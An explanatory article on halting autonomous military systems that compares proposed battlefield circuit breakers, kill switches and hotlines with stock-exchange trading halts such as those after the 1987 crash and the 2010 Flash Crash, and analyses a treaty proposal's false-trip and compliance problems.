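# Circuit breakers for autonomous military systems: automatic pauses, kill switches, human override and crisis hotlines

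## What it means to halt a weapon, and why automatic halts are proposed

A circuit breaker for an autonomous military system is a rule that pauses weapons automatically when a measured quantity, such as the number of attacks in a minute, crosses a preset limit. The name comes from household wiring by way of stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move too fast. Military writers discuss circuit breakers alongside older ways to stop armed machines or contain their mistakes: kill switches, human override, self-destruction, and hotlines between rival governments.

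Interest in the subject has grown as the weapons have developed. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that such weapons generally did not exist. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

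### Autonomous weapons and the people who watch them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This follows the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. Governments have not agreed on a common definition, and much of the international debate has used the Pentagon's 2012 wording, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive may change, since a White House memorandum of mid-2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

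An older example is the automated missile defence on US Navy ships, which Scharre described in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The crew switches on the automated mode when missiles may arrive from several directions with almost no time to respond. The system then detects incoming threats and shoots them down by itself. Countries have had such air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, though they have seldom used the automated modes in combat.

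The newer kind is the attack drone that finds its own target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area and then flies into the target it finds. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly pick out and strike a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control. It flies away from its crew, unlike the ship's system, which guards a patch of sky with its crew on board.

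People can stand in three relations to such machines, and Scharre sorts them by what the machine does while it waits for a person:

- With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval before each attack. The Pentagon's nearest term is a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- With a human "on the loop", the machine attacks on its own while a person watches and can step in. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
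- With a human "out of the loop", nobody can watch the machine and correct it in time.

Approving attacks and supervising them differ in practice when the operator does nothing. If an operator who must approve each attack faints, the attacks stop, but they continue if the operator was only supervising. The hardware alone does not determine which arrangement applies. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final call on each target.

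### Five ways to stop, on one road

Suppose a commander sends forty attack drones against a column of tanks. All forty run the same recognition software, which mistakes a line of relief trucks for the tanks, and every five seconds another drone dives at the trucks. Scharre takes such shared faults seriously because whatever makes one autonomous weapon fail may make every weapon of that type fail at once.

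Human override is an operator's power to stop a particular action that a machine is about to take. For example, an operator watching one drone's camera might see that its target has a canvas roof instead of a turret, and call off that drone while the others continue.

A kill switch lets a person or authority deliberately disable a weapon or a group of weapons. Here the commander grounds the whole swarm with one order. But somebody must first notice the strikes, work out that they are wrong and get the order through, and Scharre counts both the thinking and the transmission as part of the delay. If this takes a minute, the drones will have hit about twelve trucks by then.

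A circuit breaker can halt an attack without anyone noticing a problem. Suppose the commander's staff wrote a rule before launch that the swarm must hold fire after five attacks within thirty seconds. The swarm pauses at the fifth truck, twenty seconds in. It would also have paused at the fifth tank if the drones had found the right column, because the rule counts attacks regardless of the target. That would be a false trip, a halt when nothing the commander considered dangerous was happening. And if the drones had dived every ten seconds instead of every five, the rule would never have tripped.

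After a drone halts its attack, it can circle, fly home, land, or blow itself up. Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands and guarantees that it will not resume the attack, but it poses some risk to people below.

A hotline is a standing communication channel between rival governments or militaries for use in a crisis. It would not protect the trucks, but if they belonged to a neighbouring country, the commander's government could use it to explain that the attack was an error before the neighbour retaliates. The two governments might also have promised beforehand to report such errors to each other. That promise would be a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arms.

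A kill switch can be designed so that a weapon runs until it receives an order to stop, or so that it runs only while it keeps receiving a valid signal to continue. If an enemy jams the radio, the first design keeps running and the second halts. Engineers have to choose some lost-link behaviour (what an uncrewed system does when contact with its operator is cut) in any case. One common setting is to fly home. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that such fail-safes cannot always guarantee control, and point to the American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011.

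### Five questions to ask of any halt

Any of these arrangements can sound adequate until someone asks for details. Five questions cover those details, and all are easy to answer for a household electrical breaker.

1. What triggers the halt? The trigger is the measurement or event that starts it. In a house, it is a current above the breaker's rating.
2. Who has authority over it? The manufacturer and the electrician settled the limit when they made and installed the breaker. Nobody decides anything at the moment of danger, although a resident can also switch the circuit off by hand.
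3. How does the order arrive? There is no message to send. The excess current itself heats a metal strip or energises a magnet, which releases the switch.
4. What is the safe state? This is the condition the system enters when halted. In the house the contacts open and the wire goes dead, which is a nuisance for the freezer and harmless to nearly everyone.
5. What is the restart rule? It sets the conditions under which the system may operate again, and who decides that they are met. A resident walks to the box and pushes the lever back. If the fault is still there, the breaker trips again at almost no cost.

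These questions are easy to answer for an electrical circuit breaker because one small box holds the sensor, the rule and the switch. For the drone swarm, the sensors are over the road, the commander is at a headquarters, and the commander's order travels over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. If the swarm is restarted by mistake, trucks are lost.

### The flash war argument

Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by its damage potential, which is the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. That depends on how hazardous the task and its surroundings are, and on how long the correction takes. A thermostat can malfunction all day while its owner is out and only leave the house cold. A weapon can do serious harm during even a short delay, and the delay matters more when the other side's weapons are also automated.

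He starts by comparing it to the stock market's Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he called the military counterpart a "flash war", a feared escalation in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. His argument, as pieced together from the 2016 report and the later interview, has four premises.

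1. Automated forces react in fractions of a second. Today this holds in a narrow domain such as missile defence. Scharre expects the domain to widen over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. Rivalry pushes in that direction, because a military that keeps slower human decisions fears losing to one that does not. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, put the worry as a question: how would the United States respond to a competitor whose machines decided badly, but faster?
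2. Rivals' systems interact unpredictably. Competitors do not show each other their algorithms, so neither side can test its own system against the other's before they meet. Nor can a military solve this by making its weapons easy to predict, since an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour.
3. People cannot step in in time. They may keep the formal power to intervene, but Scharre likens them to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a motorway, who has a steering wheel and is a passenger all the same. At most they could adjust the general instructions, as a coach does from the sidelines.
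4. No referee exists to stop play. Exchanges have outside regulators who can impose a halt on everyone. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

From these he concludes that fighting could spiral beyond what either government intended, and that militaries will have to build fail-safes of their own.

A flash war could begin without a malfunction. Suppose one side programs its patrol drones to approach any radar that tracks them, and the other programs its radars to lock on to anything that approaches and to fire if it keeps coming. Each system passes its tests because the loop between them exists only once they meet. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, for example through a technical fault or human error, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts intentionally but does not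 know that it is crossing the adversary's red line. A flash war could begin either way.

The case for an automatic halt follows from the third and fourth premises. If people are too slow, the halt must work without them, and if no referee will impose it, the belligerents must install it beforehand. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that the circuit breakers exchanges adopted for single stocks after 2010 are a promising model for military AI. Scharre has been less hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that there is "no good way to do that in warfare", and that he likes the idea of a speed limit on war but does not know how anyone would apply it.

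### Why a halt costs more in war

An exchange halts trading for all its members at once, so no trader can keep selling while the others are stopped. Scharre contrasts nuclear power plants, where everyone on site wants the plant to run safely, with military systems, which face an adversary who wants them to fail.

If two opposing swarms both hold fire, both governments get time to think, but if only one does, the other side can destroy it or use the pause to advance. So each side would like the opponent to stop first, and a commander who expects the opponent to keep going has good reason to set the breaker's limit very high or leave the breaker out. The Department of Defense allows for this disadvantage in its definition of failure. It wants unintended attacks reduced to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean never engaging targets.

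An opponent can also trigger the halt deliberately, which can make holding fire unsafe. Scharre calls exploiting a system's predictable behaviour "behavioural hacking", and a fixed threshold is very predictable. An enemy who learns that a ship's defences pause after a certain number of launches can send that many cheap decoys, then fire the real missile during the pause.

It is also hard for either side to confirm that the other has stopped. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Scharre points out that the Soviets could have used the hotline to ask the Americans whether they had fired. But the Americans would have denied it even if they had, so a denial would have been little help in deciding whether the attack was real.

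Some weapons can also no longer be stopped by the time both governments want to end the fighting. Horowitz and colleagues discuss Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo also known as Poseidon. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Moscow could not recall it, Russian negotiators would spend those hours trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was already on its way. A recall function would help, but radio carries poorly under water, and hackers could exploit a torpedo's ability to accept orders after launch.

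## How stock exchanges halt trading, and when the halts fail

The automatic halts that some military writers want to borrow came out of the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. By the middle of the next day, sellers so outnumbered buyers that trading had stopped in many stocks. Several futures and options exchanges also suspended trading, without coordinating, while rumours spread that some of the clearing houses that settle trades were in financial trouble. Prices rallied that afternoon. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the US Treasury, the central bank and the two market regulators, later described 20 October as a near shutdown.

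### From the 1987 crash to the first halt

A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady investigated the crash. Its *Brady Report* (1988) focused more on the speed of the fall than on its size. Prices had dropped 30.5 per cent between late August and mid-November, far less than the 89 per cent drop from 1929 to 1932. Government deficits and overpriced shares might explain a large fall, but they could not explain why so much of it came in one day. The task force observed that the markets had stopped anyway, in a disorderly way, and that without planned halts they would remain "at the mercy of the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

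Two months after the task force reported, the exchanges were still making rules without considering the effect on related markets, according to WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination*. In May 1988 a government working group proposed that all US markets in stocks, options and futures halt for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close (then about 12 per cent), and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 20 per cent). Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the halts were meant for the rare event in which the market itself seemed to be breaking down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. He did not want to interrupt an orderly market that was falling sharply. The exchanges adopted the plan that October.

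The trigger measured how far prices had fallen since the previous close, although the speed of the fall had puzzled Brady's task force. A 12 per cent fall would trip it whether it took ten minutes or five hours. The exchanges had also set the limits in points, so as the Dow rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage fall, reaching 4.5 per cent by July 1996. Early in 1997 the exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, which were still far smaller in percentage terms than the original limits.

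On 14 October 1997, when circuit breakers had not yet halted trading, Federal Reserve governor Susan Phillips questioned whether anyone should call them a success. She pointed out that a market that had never halted had no experience of restarting (Phillips, 1997, *Circuit Breakers*).

The first halt came thirteen days later, on 27 October. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, and trading stopped for half an hour. Prices kept falling after trading resumed at 3:06, and at 3:30 the Dow reached the 550-point limit. That triggered a one-hour halt, which ended trading for the day because the market closed at four.

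The President's Working Group on Financial Markets judged both halts unnecessary. Firms had enough cash, their computers were coping with the volume, and most traders spent the first halt waiting for it to end. The next day the Dow fell further in the morning, then closed up 4.7 per cent. Out-of-date limits had caused a false trip. In April 1998 the exchanges changed the limits to falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, with the point values recalculated every quarter. A 10 per cent fall after 2:30 p.m. would no longer stop trading, so that the market could close normally.

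### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of automated trading fell into that late-afternoon gap. The main account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators of futures and of shares. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, which belongs to CME Group in Chicago. In New York time, the afternoon went like this:

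- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owns. The program aims to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Officials later confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the seller was Waddell & Reed.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, have been among the buyers. They rarely hold much for long, and now they sell. The E-mini drops about 3 per cent in four minutes.
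- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** These firms trade some 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, largely with one another, and end up holding only about 200 more than before. Other buyers have almost vanished.
- **2:45:28.** Sales of 1,100 contracts push the price down by more than 1 per cent in half a second. The exchange's software stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs, although the mutual fund's program goes on selling until 2:51.

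The program had no price limit and set its selling rate according to trading volume. When the fast traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold more. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

The five-second pause came from CME's Stop Logic feature. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. Stop Logic pauses the market when a chain of these orders would carry the price outside a preset range. It therefore acts before the predicted fall, unlike the 1988 rules, which took effect only after prices had fallen. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010) credits this with bringing back buyers and starting the recovery. CME Group was assessing its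 own product, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. But the timing supports the claim, since prices rose while the original seller was still selling.

The fall spread to shares because traders who bought cheap futures sold the matching shares, and the disruption there was worse. Many trading firms had set private limits at which their software would stop so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each firm's halt was sensible by itself, but together the halts removed most of the buyers from a market that was still open. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder quotes, which some firms post at absurd prices because they never expect to trade on them. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a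 few minutes before.

The market-wide breaker never tripped. The Dow's lowest point was about 9 per cent below the previous close, short of the 10 per cent limit. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading, because it was after 2:30 p.m.

The joint report documents the order of events well, but how much it establishes about the cause is still disputed. It is a staff report, and the two commissions stated that they took no view of its findings. It does not show that the big sale would have caused a crash on a calmer day, or that a crash could not have happened without it. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business were not convinced by the explanation.

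The role of fast traders is just as unsettled. More than 80 per cent of the financial advisers in a June 2010 survey blamed computer systems and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and that they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash.

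The dispute matters because the flash war argument is modelled on the 2010 crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writes that investigators found high-frequency algorithms to be the primary drivers of the crash, but the evidence does not settle whether they were. If *The Flash Crash* is right, the algorithms behaved as they normally did, and that behaviour became dangerous when an unusual order arrived.

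### The rules that followed

Within weeks, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual stocks. Under a trial scheme introduced in June 2010, trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent or more in the previous five minutes. A mistaken trade in Washington Post Company shares triggered the first pause a few days after the scheme began. Because the scheme reacted to trades that had already taken place, a single typing error could halt a stock.

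On 31 May 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks any trade outside a price band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. For a large company the band is usually 5 per cent either way, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, as the SEC's investor page, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, explains. The bands are wider for smaller and cheaper stocks, and they widen around the close, when large price moves are normal.

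The SEC approved new market-wide limits on the same day, and these still apply. They are now based on how far the S&P 500 falls from its previous close. A fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) ends trading for the day. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's summary, adds details that reflect the problems of 1997. Each of the two lower levels can trigger only one halt a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m., so a 15-minute halt cannot prevent trading at the close. The halts also cover trades that brokers arrange away from any exchange.

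| | Market-wide halt | Single-stock pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous close | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds |
| Authority | The exchanges, under rules the SEC approved; nobody decides on the day | The exchange where the stock has its main listing, under the same kind of rule |
| How the order arrives | Exchanges stop matching buyers with sellers | The same, for one stock |
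| Safe state | No trades in any stock; everyone keeps what they hold | No trades in that stock |
| Restart rule | Auctions reopen trading after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20 per cent fall | An auction reopens the stock after five minutes, or later if orders are badly out of balance |

A trading halt works even if the traders' machines never receive the instruction to stop, because a trade happens only when an exchange or a broker completes it. A faulty program can keep sending orders during the halt, but they will not result in trades.

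### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Halts triggered by price moves can miss a firm whose own software has gone wrong. The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its computers turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault back nine years.

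Knight's system split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old program in the system, used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the program could still stop. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but not the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened, orders reaching the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

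Knight missed several chances to notice the problem. From about 8 a.m. its system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but they were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic cutoff at the account's limit would have stopped the program almost at once.

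Knight also lacked an effective organisational kill switch. It had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old program then started running on those servers as well.

The market's own circuit breakers gave little protection against Knight's error. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC identified 37 of them in which the price moved more than 10 per cent and Knight did over half the trading. A halt triggered by price moves would have stopped Knight in some stocks and left it trading in the others.

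Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, was already meant to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. Each year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and found them adequate, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Exchanges later began to offer their own kill switches, which cut off a broker whose exposure passes a set limit, even if the broker's staff haven't noticed a problem.

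### Halts that made matters worse

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US stocks opened sharply lower. The S&P 500 fell by less than the 7 per cent that would have halted the whole market, but the single-stock bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 stocks and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Dealers keep its price close to the value of the basket by trading one against the other. With parts of the basket halted, dealers could not tell what a fund was worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. A fund that had reopened too low could then trip the upper limit of its band as its price recovered. The pauses followed the rules, but the rules treated each security separately even though their prices depended on one another.

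China suspended its market-wide circuit breaker after only four trading days. The breaker took effect at the start of January 2016 and was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A 5 per cent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

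The two limits were close together, and Chinese shares had often moved that much in a day during 2015. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further fall of 2 per cent would stop them from selling until the next day. The regulator said the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good by drawing prices towards the limit.

### Does an approaching halt speed up the fall?

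Traders call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day, the index is down 6 per cent, and a 7 per cent fall will close the market. Without a breaker, the fund might spread its sales over the afternoon to get a better price. With the breaker, it risks being unable to sell at all if it waits, so it sells now. Other sellers reason the same way, and their sales push the index to 7 per cent. On this reasoning, the effect should be stronger when the halt is longer and when the next limit is close.

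According to an opposing theory, the prospect of a pause can slow a fall as prices approach the limit, if enough traders expect the pause to restore order. Buyers then have less reason to stay away, and sellers have less reason to panic.

Faster selling just before a halt might come from the approaching halt (the magnet effect) or from bad news. The two are hard to tell apart because an index gets near its limit only on days when it is already falling. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets faced this problem when it studied the halts of 27 October 1997, and it found no clear magnet effect before the first one. The Dow had come within seven points of the limit at 1:59 p.m., then recovered about 70 points in eleven minutes.

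Trading before the second halt looked more like a magnet effect. Between the reopening and the close, the stocks in the S&P 500 fell at 0.10 per cent a minute, compared with 0.03 per cent before the first halt and 0.01 per cent in the morning. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also widened. But the fall slowed just before 3:30, when a magnet effect should have been strongest. The group concluded that one afternoon could not settle the question.

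The next American test came in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Before then, the market-wide breaker had tripped only in 1997, according to the brokerage Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. In 2020 it tripped four times in eight trading days, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after the index fell 7 per cent. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. Trading restarted each time, and the index never fell as far as 13 per cent, though it closed down 12 per cent on 16 March.

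A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts. It found no significant magnet effect and judged that the halts had calmed the market, but its members had helped to run the system they were judging. Still, the contrast with China fits the theory, because a trader in New York who failed to sell before the 7 per cent limit had to wait only 15 minutes, and the next limit was six percentage points away. On 16 March the market still fell a long way after the halt, so a pause can give people time to think without changing their minds.

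In April 2025, when new American tariffs drove down share prices worldwide, the Osaka exchange briefly halted trading in Japanese stock index futures. The American market stayed open on 4 April, when the S&P 500 fell about 6 per cent.

### What makes a market halt possible

These halts depend on arrangements that are easy to overlook because exchanges had most of them before they had circuit breakers.

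1. *One operator with legal power over every trader.* The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the exchange activates the breaker, and individual traders do not. The futures pause of 2010 was simple because the E-mini trades in one place. Shares trade in many places, so there the single operator is really a single rule, which the SEC can enforce against every exchange and broker. When firms halted on their own in May 2010, the market they left behind got worse.
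2. *A shared price record.* Everyone accepts the same figure for the S&P 500, so nobody can dispute that it has fallen 7 per cent. The record has to keep up with events, too. In October 1987 reports of trades ran late, and Knight's staff watched a screen that fell behind its own orders.
3. *A common clock.* A five-minute average or a 15-second limit means the same thing everywhere only if the exchanges agree on the time. If their clocks differed by a few seconds, one exchange would go on trading a stock that another had halted, which in May 2010 was long enough for thousands of trades.
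4. *A pause that exposes nobody to attack.* Traders keep their shares and their money during a halt, and no rival can take them while the market is closed. The pause can still cost money. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets warned that closing early on a day when many options expire could cause severe losses, because firms could not adjust their positions in time. Exchanges can also cancel the worst trades afterwards, as they did in 2010.

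## The proposal for a battlefield circuit breaker

In *Preventing a flash war*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a battlefield circuit breaker, though they concede that two armies at war have no operator above them who could stop both. Brown commands an American infantry battalion. Gould is a doctoral student in mathematics who used to work for an investment firm, and Hamilton, a former bond trader and artilleryman, lectures on military leadership at Oxford.

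They expect military software to aim at winning, and escalation can look like the best way to win the fight at hand even when it starts a wider war. They do not think that putting a person in charge removes the danger. In one of their examples, a system warns that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan and offers several responses. A commander with minutes to decide cannot check the report or consult the contingency plans, and so will probably take the machine's advice. The proposal has four parts:

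1. *An escalation metric.* It would combine measurable signs that a conflict is growing, such as the rise in the number of combatants, the spread to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.
2. *A treaty.* States would agree to build a breaker based on this metric into all their military AI. That includes the software that advises commanders as well as the weapons.
3. *A partial pause.* If the fighting escalates too fast, every system suspends or scales back offensive action for a time. Surveillance, reconnaissance and the search for targets continue, so that commanders can see what is happening.
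4. *Simulations.* The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would model escalating conflicts and test the breaker in them before anyone negotiates over it.

The proposal relies on a treaty because there is no operator to order a halt. If every system carries the same circuit breaker, nobody has to give that order when a halt is needed. The proposal cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, as a precedent.

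They also address the worry that a breaker would favour aggressors, who could seize what they want while staying under the threshold. They reply that designers could make the metric sensitive to subtler kinds of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They would still accept defenders losing some ground if that kept a skirmish from becoming a war. Defence ministries are unlikely to accept this so readily. If the paratroopers had already landed when the breaker tripped, the pause would leave them in place, and trying to dislodge them would count as offensive action.

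The proposal leaves two of the five questions about any halt unanswered. It does not explain how thousands of weapons on both sides would register at the same moment that the metric had crossed its limit, when each side has its own sensors and is jamming the other's radios. It also has no restart rule. The pause is meant to be temporary, but the proposal does not specify how long it would last or who would end it. This omission matters more because the search for targets continues during the pause. Both armies would come out of it with long lists of new targets and no equivalent of the auction that stock exchanges use to clear the orders that pile up during a halt.

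Others have suggested less ambitious arrangements. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, describes automated warning systems that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors. One military could install these without a treaty, though pausing alone would put it at a disadvantage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, which would not stop any weapons but might keep an accident from escalating.

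### What the metric would count

A stock exchange can use price as its trigger because every trade already produces one. Battles produce no comparable figure. Each side knows roughly how many soldiers it has committed but hides the number from the other. Treaty drafters would also have to agree on what to count, since a swarm of forty drones with one operator might count as one combatant or forty.

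Suppose the drafters choose a formula that adds up the percentage increases over the past hour in combatants, fronts and types of weapon, and the breaker trips when the total reaches 100. A border skirmish involves 400 soldiers on one front, with four types of weapon. One side then fires a ballistic missile at the other's capital. If the drafters did not count a capital as a front, the only change is from four types of weapon to five, so the total is 25 and the breaker does not trip. If 400 reservists arrive by lorry instead, the total is 100 and the breaker trips, even if the reservists have not fired a shot.

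Giving more weight to more destructive weapons would fix this example. States would then have to negotiate the weights, and each would want its rival's best weapons to count most. Any formula would also be designed for the kind of war its drafters expected. Horowitz and colleagues observe that rule-based automation often improves reliability in predictable settings, such as an airliner's autopilot, but often performs poorly in novel ones. A battlefield breaker would also be rule-based, and it would have to work in a crisis nobody had planned for.

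### False trips and missed escalations

Making the metric more sensitive, as proposed for subtle aggression, also makes the breaker easier to trip by mistake. If a breaker that is always on had a 1 in 100,000 chance of tripping falsely each minute, it would halt both armies by mistake about five times a year, because a year has 525,600 minutes.

Real runaway escalation is presumably much rarer than false halts. If it happened once in ten years and the breaker detected it nine times out of ten, fewer than 2 per cent of all halts would be genuine. Commanders would soon treat a halt as a fault to work around. The two sides could switch the breaker on only in a crisis, but a thirty-day crisis would still have a 35 per cent chance of at least one false halt.

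They could also require both sides' sensors to detect escalation in the same minute before the breaker trips. This almost eliminates false trips, but it also misses more real escalations. If each side detects 90 per cent of them, both detect only 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Either side can also block the halt by reporting that nothing is wrong, and the winning side has a reason to. If either side's sensors can trip the breaker alone, it misses fewer escalations but trips falsely more often, and the losing side can force a halt by reporting an escalation that isn't happening.

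| Who must detect escalation | False halts | Real escalations caught | How one side can abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed set of sensors | About 5 a year | 90 per cent | Whoever controls the sensors controls the halt |
| Both sides | About 1 in 19,000 years | 81 per cent | Either can block a halt |
| Either side | About 10 a year | 99 per cent | Either can force a halt |

The figure of 19,000 years assumes that the two sides make mistakes independently. A solar storm or a third country's missile test could fool both at once. If even one false alarm in a hundred on one side coincided with a false alarm on the other, joint false halts would occur about once every 19 years. That may still be tolerable, and joint detection would even rise a little if both sides tended to miss the same events.

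The assumed 90 per cent detection rate may be too high. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop exercise, run with the Hoover Institution at Stanford, in which the United States and China sent large drone fleets into a South China Sea crisis. The article noted that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as a risk of weapons that use AI for targeting, and a circuit breaker's sensors could be unreliable there too.

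### Would either side obey?

Brown, Gould and Hamilton use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why military software might escalate a conflict. In this problem from game theory, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. The same problem could undermine their proposed treaty.

Suppose the breaker trips, and each government can either obey the halt or secretly override it. The table gives one side's scores under three sets of assumptions, where higher is better. The other side faces the same scores.

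| What happens | Pause leaves forces exposed | Mutual violation is ruinous | Defences stay active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both obey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You ignore the halt, your rival obeys | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| You obey, your rival ignores the halt | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Both ignore the halt | −3 | −10 | −3 |
| Your better choice | Ignore it, whatever your rival does | The opposite of what your rival does | Obey, whatever your rival does |

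If the pause leaves forces exposed, each government does better by ignoring it, whatever its rival does. A government that ignores the pause gains 2 instead of 0 if its rival obeys, and loses 3 instead of 5 if its rival also ignores it. Both governments reason this way, so both ignore the pause and each loses 3.

Between nuclear powers, a mutual violation might be far worse. If that outcome scores −10, a government that expects its rival to cheat should obey, since losing 5 is better than losing 10, but one that expects its rival to obey should still cheat. Cheating has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the rival will obey is above five in seven, or about 71 per cent, so a state's good record of compliance would give its rival more reason to cheat.

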